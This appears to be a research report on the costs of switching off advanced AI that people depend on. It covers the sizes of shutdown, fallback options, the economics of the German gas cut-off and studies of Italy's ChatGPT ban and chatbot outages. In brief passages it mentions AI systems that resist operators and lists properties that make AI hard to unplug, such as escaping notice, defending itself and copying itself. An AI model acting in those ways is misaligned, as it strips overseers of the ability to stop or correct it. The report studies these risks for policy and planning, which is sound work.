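# Keeping research, production and services running if advanced AI is switched off

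## What it means to switch off AI that people depend on

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately ending its operation while people are still using it, whereas an outage is an unplanned interruption. Much of the writing on AI shutdown concerns systems that might resist their operators, but shutting down a system that doesn't resist can also cause problems. Laboratories, firms and public services arrange their work around a system, and when someone stops it, their work stops too or continues more slowly and with more mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, withdrew its two most capable models from all customers after an order from the US government. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of who may halt a running AI system, opens with this episode.

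The harm a shutdown does to users depends on how much they lose when the system is switched off, given the substitutes available to them. This report calls that loss dependence. Heavy use is a poor guide to it. A translator who uses a chatbot all day depends on it very little if she can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute. But a bank that uses a model for one check a night may depend on it completely, because it has scrapped the software that used to do the check and lost the staff who understood it.

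### How people reach a model

A model behind a chatbot or software agent is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set by a long automated computation called training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto specialised chips, which compute a reply to each request. This step is called inference. For frontier models, the most capable at a given time, inference takes place in data centres, which are buildings that house many of these chips and supply them with power and cooling.

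The company that runs a frontier model, the provider, usually keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A hospital or bank that puts the model to work is a deployer: its software sends a request to the provider's data centre and acts on the reply. Often the deployer reaches the model through another firm's product. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of how financial firms could keep services going when AI fails, Shelby (2026) observes that AI often enters a firm inside a purchased product and isn't listed in the firm's register of things it relies on. Such a deployer may not learn which model it was using until the model is switched off. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

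Some AI use can be stopped at each link in this chain. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, lists Anthropic's power to slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells a switch that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But Axios adds that no single switch can turn off a strong AI system, because it runs across many computers.

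### Four sizes of shutdown

Shutdowns come in four sizes, which differ mainly in what keeps running. In the smallest, a provider withdraws one model and continues to sell the others. Providers routinely do this with old models. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives notice and a transition period of varying length, and customers move their own work to another model. Withdrawing a model because it is dangerous happens faster and can affect more models. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for AI companies, allows for withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether going back to one would fix the problem.

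Losing a whole provider is more serious. A bankruptcy, a court order or an attack could take away every model the company sells, old and new, along with whatever customers have built on its platform. Shelby gives the example of a single provider whose model sits under a firm's customer-service assistant, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Losing all of these at once may be critical even if no single use is, and a firm that assesses each tool separately will miss that risk.

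No one has ever shut down all frontier models. Such a shutdown would presumably follow a finding that any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, whichever company sells it. *Deployment Corrections* describes an imagined case that could lead to one. Users of a leaked model work out how to defeat the safeguards on a rival company's model, the rival takes its model off the market, and officials and companies hold emergency meetings on whether other models must be withdrawn too. Keeping a second supplier, the standard precaution, would not help in a full shutdown because the second supplier would have stopped as well.

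The largest shutdown cuts the computing, networks or power on which AI systems run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. For a system that had spread to personal computers, the paper suggests further research into cutting parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. It is unclear whether any of these would work, but they would stop card payments, telephones and hospital records, including those that use no AI.

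All of these end a service that is running, which a halt to new development does not do. People who argue about "stopping AI" often confuse the two. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to halt development and so prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better training methods, and would allow no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Existing models would keep running, so inspectors would have to check whether a given set of chips is answering requests or training a new model. A hospital that uses AI could keep using its current model,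 but would wait longer for a better one.

Perez makes the same distinction about the frontier companies' own calls, in September 2026, to pace development. Those calls concern speed and leave open how anyone would stop a system already in use. But a halt to development that comes too late would also involve shutting down running systems. Scher and colleagues want an early halt partly because, once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, controls must cover inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive.

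### The dependence argument

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) grants that an off switch is often a practical safeguard. It works when people can spot the danger in time, confine it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. Dependence on AI undermines the last condition in steps.

An organisation hands a task to an AI system because the system does it better or more cheaply. It then stops paying for its fallback, the arrangement by which the task would continue without the usual system. Staff move on or lose practice, nobody maintains the old software, nobody trains successors. This changes the price of stopping, which is roughly:

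cost of stopping = value of the work with the system − value of the work with the best remaining fallback

Switching off an AI system does more harm as the fallback decays, even if the system itself never improves. The provider, deployer or government that can stop the system must bear that harm or answer for it. If they weigh it against the expected harm of leaving the system on, they will act only when leaving it on looks worse, so they will tolerate more danger as the fallback decays.

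Concern about depending on machines long predates computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its modern machinery after a treatise persuaded its people to do so. "The Book of the Machines" argued that humans could no longer survive the loss of their machines and that this bondage had grown too gradually to notice. It urged people to give up machines while they still could, since stopping would only do more harm the longer they waited.

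In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed a passage that had troubled him. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, and Joy had found it quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski imagined a society that lets machines make more and more decisions because their decisions turn out better, until the decisions that keep the society going are too complex for people to make. Once people depend on the machines this much, "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage explains why people would delegate decisions to machines, but not why they would keep no backup.

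When an AI system that people depend on is switched off, different groups lose different things, and each has a reason to oppose the shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a meeting with British foreign-policy officials, lists this dependence among six properties that can make a system hard to switch off, a quality it calls "un-unpluggability". The other five are gaining power too fast, escaping notice, having no single point of failure, being able to defend itself, and copying itself and expanding. The essay compares systems that other valuable things depend on to banks that are "too big to fail". It predicts that pressure from dependence will arrive before the more exotic obstacles, and that it may come as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need.

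Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why the reserve of human skill disappears. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to rivals that do not, so they have little choice but to delegate. Skills also begin to vanish before machines can do the work, because once people expect a task to be automated, firms stop training for it and individuals stop learning it. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Its authors' broader fear is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They doubt that limits on AI would hold for long, since the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Their argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, not measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all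 assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a shutdown would interrupt.

Decades of research on automation support the link between delegating a skill and losing it, and *AI Debris* (2026) draws on that research to argue that removing a system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced. How long recovery takes is far less certain. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to regain it. That figure is a result of the model's equations, not a forecast. Experiments can test the more modest prediction that skills return more slowly after AI is removed than they were lost.

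The known withdrawals provide limited evidence on whether higher costs make companies more reluctant to switch off a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and *Deployment Corrections* notes that not many users depended on either by then. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, had also been public for only three days. None of these cases shows whether a company would pull a model that thousands of organisations had relied on for years.

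Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and its physical access to it, and still find it harder to stop because there is no workable alternative. But they deny that this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures for changing over all make stopping easier. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly do the work without AI. Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if it exists only on paper, without staff or money. People count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work unaided, and they practise it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. The main risk there is that managers, seeing the assistant do well, shrink the contact centre.

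This reply refutes the claim that dependence is inevitable, but not the claim that dependence develops when nobody pays to prevent it. The second claim seems to me more worrying in practice, because spare staff and rehearsals cost money in every year that nothing goes wrong. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies to this kind of spending.

### The ladder of fallbacks

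Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what could replace them. A substitutable dependency can be replaced by another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. A degradable one can fall back to something simpler, such as a manual process or rule-based software. An irreducible one has no viable fallback, so the service fails without it. For practical planning, it helps to rank the fallbacks in finer steps: another frontier model, an older version of the same model, an open-weight model run locally, conventional software, and finally people.

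A hypothetical hospital task shows what is lost when a frontier model is switched off. When a patient leaves, someone must write a discharge summary for the family doctor, covering what was wrong, what the hospital did, which medicines changed and why, and what needs watching. Suppose the model reads the whole record, drafts the summary and flags medicines that conflict, and a hospital doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

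Another frontier model may write drafts that are just as good, but doctors who were used to the old model's mistakes will no longer know where to look for errors. The hospital also needs permission to send patients' records to a different company, and the change could take weeks if nobody arranged this beforehand. Shelby advises putting a layer of software between the hospital's own systems and the model, so that engineers can swap providers without rebuilding everything.

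Using an older version from the same provider spares the hospital the new contract and most of the technical work, but it lowers the quality of the draft. The draft still arrives on time and in the usual format, but it may omit a medicine that a consultant stopped in the second week. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Monitors that check whether the service is running will not detect it, so the doctor has to go back to reading more of the record, and has to know that this is necessary.

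An open-weight model can run on the hospital's own machines without a provider or an internet connection. Its drafts may be weaker still, and the hospital must already own the chips and employ someone who can run them. A hospital that waited until the week of a shutdown to buy the equipment would probably struggle to get it, because every other hospital would want it too.

Conventional software can fill in a template from the database with dates, test results and the current list of medicines, and can check that list against a fixed table of dangerous combinations. But a person must now explain why the medicine changed and what the family doctor should worry about.

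The last fallback is for a doctor to write the whole summary from the record. A well-written one may be as good as any the model produced, but writing it takes time, and patients wait for beds in the meantime. There is also a less visible loss if younger doctors have only ever corrected drafts, because they would be writing their first summaries during the emergency.

The size of the shutdown decides which of these fallbacks are there to use:

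| Shutdown | Another frontier model | Older version | Open-weight model run locally | Conventional software | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model withdrawn | Yes | Usually, unless the provider pulls it too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One provider lost | Yes, from a different provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All frontier models stopped | No | Depends on where the order draws the line | Depends on where the order draws the line | Yes | Yes |
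| Computing, networks or power cut | No | No | Only with the hospital's own power, and if the order permits it | Only with the hospital's own power | Yes, with whatever records they can still reach |

The substitutes that preserve the most quality are thus the first to become unavailable as a shutdown grows, and an efficient organisation has most reason to neglect the ones that would survive the largest shutdown. Perez's proposed reforms include fallbacks that work without AI for such situations. A hospital whose only backup is a second AI supplier is prepared for the two smaller shutdowns. In a larger one, it would have to rely on what its doctors can still do without AI.

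## Counting the cost of a lost input: the debate over Russian gas

A hospital can list its own fallbacks and guess what each would cost. The loss to a whole country is harder to estimate, because thousands of firms adapt at once and each one's loss depends on how well the others manage. Germany needed such an estimate when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because it bought about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. Economists, companies and trade unions argued over what would happen if Germany embargoed the gas or Russia cut it off, and they published forecasts. Russia cut off the gas that summer, and the outcome showed whose forecasts had been closer.

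Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues (2022) published the most disputed forecast, *What if?*, less than two weeks after the invasion. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only about 5 of the lost 55 percentage points, and that power stations could free almost 20 more by burning coal instead. That left households, factories and services with about 30% less gas for a year.

They then estimated the cost of the gap in two ways. The first used a detailed model of trade between industries and countries, in which a gas shortage can spread down a supply chain but firms can also buy goods from abroad. This produced an estimated loss of 0.2–0.3% of national spending. The second treated the whole economy as a single producer that combines gas with everything else. This produced an estimated loss of 2.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.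 They published a range of 0.5% to 3%.

### The elasticity of substitution

The simpler calculation depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily other inputs replace a lost one. Formally, it is the percentage by which users cut one input, relative to the others, when its relative price rises by 1%. Bachmann and colleagues assumed 0.1 for gas, so a 10% price rise would make Germans use about 1% less of it. If output is 1 in normal times, output after the loss is

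Y = [s·a^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r), with r = (e − 1)/e

Here s is the input's share of all costs, a is the fraction still available, and e is the elasticity. When e is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = a^s. The amounts of all other inputs, including labour and machines, stay fixed.

In an invented example, an input makes up 1% of costs and users lose 90% of it, so s = 0.01 and a = 0.1. At e = 0.5, r is −1, and 0.1 to the power −1 is 10. The bracket is then 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 = 1.09. Raising this to the power −1 gives 0.917, so output falls by 8.3%. At e = 0.2, r is −4, and 0.1 to the power −4 is 10,000. The bracket is then 100.99, and output falls by 68%. The table also shows a milder case in which users lose 20% of the same input.

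| Elasticity (e) | Fall in output if 20% of the input is lost | Fall in output if 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 68% |

At a low elasticity, the missing input becomes a bottleneck, and workers and machines are still available but can do little without it. At an elasticity of exactly zero, output falls by the same percentage as the input, however small the input's share of costs. The table also shows that the elasticity hardly matters for a small loss, at least over this range, but matters a great deal for a large one.

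François Geerolf, an economist at the French research institute OFCE, attacked the forecast on this point in *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo*. He put a 30% gas shortfall into the same formula and got a loss of 2.3% of GDP with an elasticity of 0.1, but 15.3% with 0.04. Bachmann and colleagues had called 0.1 cautious because it was below most published estimates. Geerolf checked the data behind a survey of them and found that the estimates varied widely. The average for gas was 0.18, but a quarter were 0.05 or lower, which would mean losing at least 11.3% of GDP.

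He also doubted that a single elasticity exists. A chemical plant can find another way to heat a boiler but cannot replace the gas it uses as a raw material, so substitution may be easy at first but become impossible as gas use falls. When an energy-intensive firm closes because gas has become too expensive, it stops using gas without substituting anything for it, and it also stops using its workers and machines, which the formula assumes are still producing.

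### What happened in Germany

Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that a cut-off could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Forecasts of the fall in output were 6% from a union-financed institute, up to 12% in a study paid for by the trade union federation, and 12.7% in one paid for by a business association. Germany's central bank, which had no such sponsor, put the loss at 5.1%. On television, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible, and his government kept buying Russian gas.

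Russia reduced gas deliveries from June 2022 and shut the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared the forecasts with what happened. Two of the three had worked on the original forecast, so they were partly assessing their own work. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of the three previous years. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

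Nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, so these figures don't measure the cost of the cut-off directly. But a forecast of a 12% loss could be right only if the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12%.

The feared chain reaction did not happen either. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by almost 20%, but production in the rest of industry declined only slightly, because customers could import products that take a lot of gas to make. BASF, for example, sharply cut ammonia production at its main German site and supplied its German customers with ammonia from its plants abroad and from other countries. Moll and colleagues conclude that an economy can replace an input more easily than its individual factories can, because even if a plant cannot run without gas, its customers can buy elsewhere.

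Mild weather did little to help Germany, though a common objection is that the country was lucky with both the weather and imports. The winter averaged 2.9°C, compared with 3.0°C over the previous four winters, and Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022 to milder temperatures. Hamilton (2023) also rejects the mild-winter explanation in his *Discussion of “The Power of Substitution”*.

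The point about imports is much stronger. Over those nine months, the cut-off removed gas equal to 41% of Germany's normal use, and extra gas from other countries, above all Norway, replaced 33 percentage points of that. Much of the other new supply was liquefied gas brought by ship. Hamilton adds that Germany passed much of the cut-off on to France, Belgium and Switzerland. So Germans had about a fifth less gas, compared with the 30% drop assumed in the original forecast.

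Germany's experience shows that gas had some substitutes, since industrial output would otherwise have fallen by about a quarter. But a 20% shortage causes only a small loss at any elasticity in the table, so the episode provides very little evidence about what happens when people lose nearly all of an input.

It also helped that Germany let the price of gas rise and paid users a lump sum based on their past use, so anyone who saved a unit of gas still saved its full market price. Hassan's (2023) *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* stresses that forecasts of this kind assume such price signals remain in place, and that governments have often failed to preserve them.

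The other condition concerns spending. Hamilton points out that the formula assumes workers and machines stay fully employed, although a recession is defined by their not being so. After past oil shocks, Americans stopped buying cars that used a lot of fuel, and car workers lost their jobs. Germany largely avoided this because households could turn down their heating without cancelling other purchases. Moll and colleagues concede that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original forecast.

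### Why the elasticity changes

The elasticity is lowest in the first days after a loss. A glassworks probably cannot switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but given enough time it can, and at least one German firm did. The longer users have to adjust, the more they can substitute, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. This is why Bachmann and colleagues wanted any embargo to start in spring, when heating demand was about to fall and firms would have until winter to adapt.

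The same reasoning applies to a firm that loses its AI model and needs weeks to arrange another. A loss that looks catastrophic over a day can therefore be moderate over a year, if the firm survives those weeks.

But the elasticity can also fall before anything is lost, if people get rid of the alternatives. Germany had declined to build terminals for liquefied gas while pipeline gas was cheap. When Russian pipeline deliveries stopped, it had to rely on terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, because its first terminal didn't open until December 2022. New German terminals supplied only about 3% of normal consumption that winter.

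AI users face the same temptation with old software and trained staff. If a country in the invented example started with an elasticity of 1 and, over some years, scrapped enough alternatives to lower it to 0.2, the damage from losing 90% of the input would rise from 2.3% of output to 68%. Its spending on the input could stay at 1% throughout, so anyone who watched only the spending would miss the change.

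### How much of the economy depends on AI now

Most of the large numbers in the news about AI describe investment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026. He expects the American data-centre buildout to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. This money pays for future capacity, so the totals are a poor guide to what a hospital or bank would lose if its model stopped tonight.

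In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the American economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the boom's economic effect while the building continues. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but finds that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to American output. Rising share prices make people feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%. If the building stopped and the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

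Furman's figures cover only lost investment and lost wealth. They leave out any benefit from using AI, so they don't measure the cost of switching it off. The financial losses and the loss of AI services can happen separately. Share prices could crash while AI services kept running, or a temporary shutdown could stop work in thousands of offices while data centre construction continued. A long shutdown would probably cause both kinds of loss, since few investors would pay for data centres whose models nobody was allowed to run.

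Revenue is a better input to the formula because it measures what users pay. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), Bernstein puts the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion. If that is a year's sales, it equals about 0.9% of US GDP on Furman's figures, and US customers spend less than that because some customers are abroad. So AI's share of costs today is at most about 1%, as in the invented example, and close to gas's share of the German economy before the crisis.

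However, the bill understates dependence on AI. A firm keeps sending requests to a model until one more is worth only what it costs, so the price reflects the least valuable request. The most valuable ones may be worth hundreds of times as much. Competition keeps the price low. Furman remarks in the same conversation that users can switch from Claude to ChatGPT with almost no trouble, and Bernstein notes that the industry's operating losses are much larger than Amazon's or Google's were when they started out. The figures also barely include the use of free chatbots and of open-weight models that firms run on their own machines.

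The elasticity is much harder to estimate than the share. Experts' estimates for gas differed by a factor of several, even with decades of price data. For AI, the best evidence so far comes from short interruptions, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Furman's remarks suggest that the elasticity is high when a single provider fails, because customers can switch to a rival. He also thinks older models are good enough for most people's purposes, which would help in a larger shutdown if the order allowed those models to keep running.

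Another way to estimate the loss is to look at how much AI has added so far. Furman sees signs that AI has raised productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". If firms could go back to their pre-AI methods, the country would lose roughly what AI has added, which on his reading is still small. A shutdown today would therefore most likely cause a modest loss for the economy as a whole, after a bad first few weeks. Some firms would fare far worse than average because they have already dropped the old methods.

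This estimate may not hold for long. Bernstein calculates that the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned investment. Even the lower figure is about 6% of today's US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, losing 90% of an input with that share would cut output by 35%, compared with 8.3% at a share of 1%.

### Where the gas comparison fails

When Germany lost Russian gas, it bought from other suppliers, including Norway. If only one country switched off its AI models, its firms could still buy software or analysis from places where AI ran, much as BASF brought in ammonia. If every frontier model in the world stopped, there would be no other supplier of models, and firms could not import new work produced with them either.

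Gas can also be stored, which gives its users time. Russia reduced deliveries in steps over several months while Germany filled its storage tanks, and the tanks were still about 65% full when winter ended. Moll and colleagues calculate that they would have been about 25% full even if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April. A firm can keep code and documents that an AI model has already produced, but it can't store answers to questions that no one has asked yet.

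High gas prices led the users who could most easily do without gas to give it up, so officials didn't have to choose them. An order to switch off an AI model would instead remove it from a cancer clinic and an advertising agency at the same time. Prices could still allocate the remaining computing for older models, but the agency might outbid the clinic, so a government would probably have to set priorities itself.

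The formula also fails when the input is lost completely. With the input's share still at 1%, output falls by 2% if the elasticity is 2, but falls to zero at any elasticity of 1 or less. That can't be right for AI today, since the world economy functioned without chatbots as recently as 2021. Output need not fall below what people could produce then, as long as enough of them can still work that way. Furman's greatest worry about a recession is relevant here. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, he fears that companies that had laid off workers because of AI would use a downturn as the moment not to hire them back.

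## Short interruptions measured: Italy's ChatGPT ban and chatbot outages

Sudden losses of access give some evidence of how easily users can replace AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, responded to the authority's concerns, and restored access four weeks later, on 28 April.

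Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) defines it as an outside event, such as an abrupt change of policy, that happens to resemble random assignment. Comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who don't can mislead, because the users may already be more skilled or more motivated. But Italian programmers lost ChatGPT because of where they lived, whatever their skill. Researchers usually can't see how each person did each task, however, so they can measure a drop in output without knowing what caused it.

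The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

If Italian output fell from 100 to 90 while French output fell from 100 to 96, the estimated effect of the ban would be a loss of 6. Subtracting the French change removes the influence of anything that affected both countries, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the ban, output in the two countries would have changed by the same amount.

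### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Less than three weeks after the ban began, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They used timestamped records of public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

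The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are finished versions of programs packaged for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such users in Italy, so about a dozen fewer people published a release on each of the two days. The margin of error on the 50% figure runs from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of coding activity showed no statistically significant change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

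Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers lost the time looking for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% that week. If they are right, the drop mostly reflects time spent regaining access to ChatGPT, and is weak evidence of how programmers would do without it.

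A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users for four workdays before the ban and four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians became less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or requested change). Users with newer accounts produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted their code more often. Experienced users closed fewer issues, but their output otherwise changed little.

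The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. The 2023 paper found no clear change in broad output, and its 50% drop was in releases alone. The 2024 paper combines releases with much more common actions, such as saving a change to the code, so even a halving of releases would barely change its combined measure. It also averages over four days, while the 2023 result covers only the first two. In both papers, the losses are mainly among users with older accounts and involve finishing work (publishing a version or closing an issue). The 2024 result is the better guide to how much Italian programmers produced.

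Surprisingly, newcomers did better. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them bad code and they couldn't tell. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code* and reached the opposite conclusion about newcomers. They counted new projects, saved changes and proposals to add code to a project, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban. The fall was concentrated among the newest quarter of users, who had still not fully recovered a month after access returned. Programmers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

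| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied after the ban began | Two business days, then three more | Four workdays | Eight weeks, four of them under the ban |
| Overall result | Releases halved for two days among users with an organisation; no clear change in broader output | No clear change in output; fewer issues closed | Output down 6.4% during the ban |
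| Result for newer users | No clear change in releases | About 8% more likely to produce something on a given day | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues think the loss didn't show up in the 2024 study because it stopped after four days. This is hard to accept, because in their own weekly figures the largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days. Counting methods don't explain the conflict either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky still found gains for newcomers when they counted actions instead of days with any activity. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of a new user, but it isn't clear why either difference would turn a gain into a loss.

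Chance may have affected these results. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their calculation as if the ban had begun a week earlier. Their measure of accepted code fell even though there was no ban yet, by about half as much as the gain they reported for newcomers. The longer study seems more reliable on the average effect, but the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

Many programmers still had access to AI during the ban. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working, and VPNs gave access to ChatGPT itself, though many employers forbid them. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference to their results, which are similar for the first week alone, when few people would have had one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so some people had probably got round the ban within that week. All three studies therefore probably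 understate the harm a complete loss of AI would have done at the time.

These results concern an early product. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and it was much worse at programming than current models. Users had adopted it so recently that they still knew how they had worked before.

### Italian share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how investors reacted to the ban. According to *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of the economics of generative AI, their main finding was that the total value of Italian shares was about 2.5% lower during the ban than in the three months before it.

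This is too large to represent four weeks of lost work. Suppose a company's shares are worth 12 times its annual profit. Even if it earned nothing for four weeks, it would lose a thirteenth of a year's profit, or about 0.6% of its share price. Investors must have expected a longer ban, feared stricter rules to come, or reacted to something unrelated to ChatGPT. A simple comparison of share prices before and during the ban cannot separate these explanations. At most, the figure shows that investors may value a company less because it might lose AI, before it has lost much work.

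### Chatbot outages and share trading

Outages are shorter than the Italian ban but happen far more often, so researchers can average over many of them. They also start at times unrelated to the work being studied. Stock exchanges suit this research because they record every trade to a fraction of a second.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that American investors traded fewer shares when ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Trading volume fell more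 for companies that had just published news, and more among professional investors than among the general public.

A 10% fall is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old. Chong compares it with earlier research, which found that a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers reduces trading by 3–7% on its first full day. The average covers only eight outages, so an unrelated quiet afternoon could affect it.

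A larger study, Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), found a smaller drop, though only for private investors. It covered 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024, averaging 101 minutes. For each share, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, and the same test showed no significant effect when it treated the day before as the day of the outage.

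Fewer trades do not necessarily harm anyone, since an investor who buys at three o'clock instead of noon usually loses very little. The market may even have worked better during the outages that Xiaoxue He studied, as the cost of trading fell by about 4% on one common measure and prices swung about 9% less. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they overreact together. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by private investors predicted price falls that reversed within days. This reversal appeared weaker during outages, although the statistical evidence for that is thin.

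Cheng and colleagues also found that share prices moved less during outages, but attributed this to fewer well-informed people trading. They think AI makes share prices more accurate in the long run. Neither study had data on what investors asked ChatGPT, so the disagreement is hard to settle. A longer loss may have different effects. According to Xiaoxue He's summary of their work, Even-Tov and colleagues found that investors' portfolios became more volatile during the Italian ban, with no change in performance after allowing for risk.

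These estimates may be too low for a loss of all chatbots, because investors can open a rival chatbot when ChatGPT fails. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic addressed this in a March 2026 paper. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by LeCompte, describes its design. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic collected outages from March 2023 to November 2025 of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of chatbot use. They separated severe failures at one provider from failures at several at once, which happened again on 3 September 2026. They focused on outages that coincided with company news and continued past the close of trading, and compared each company's share return with that of similar companies. If switching protects investors, the reaction to news should change most when several providers fail together.

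### Programmers during outages in 2025 and 2026

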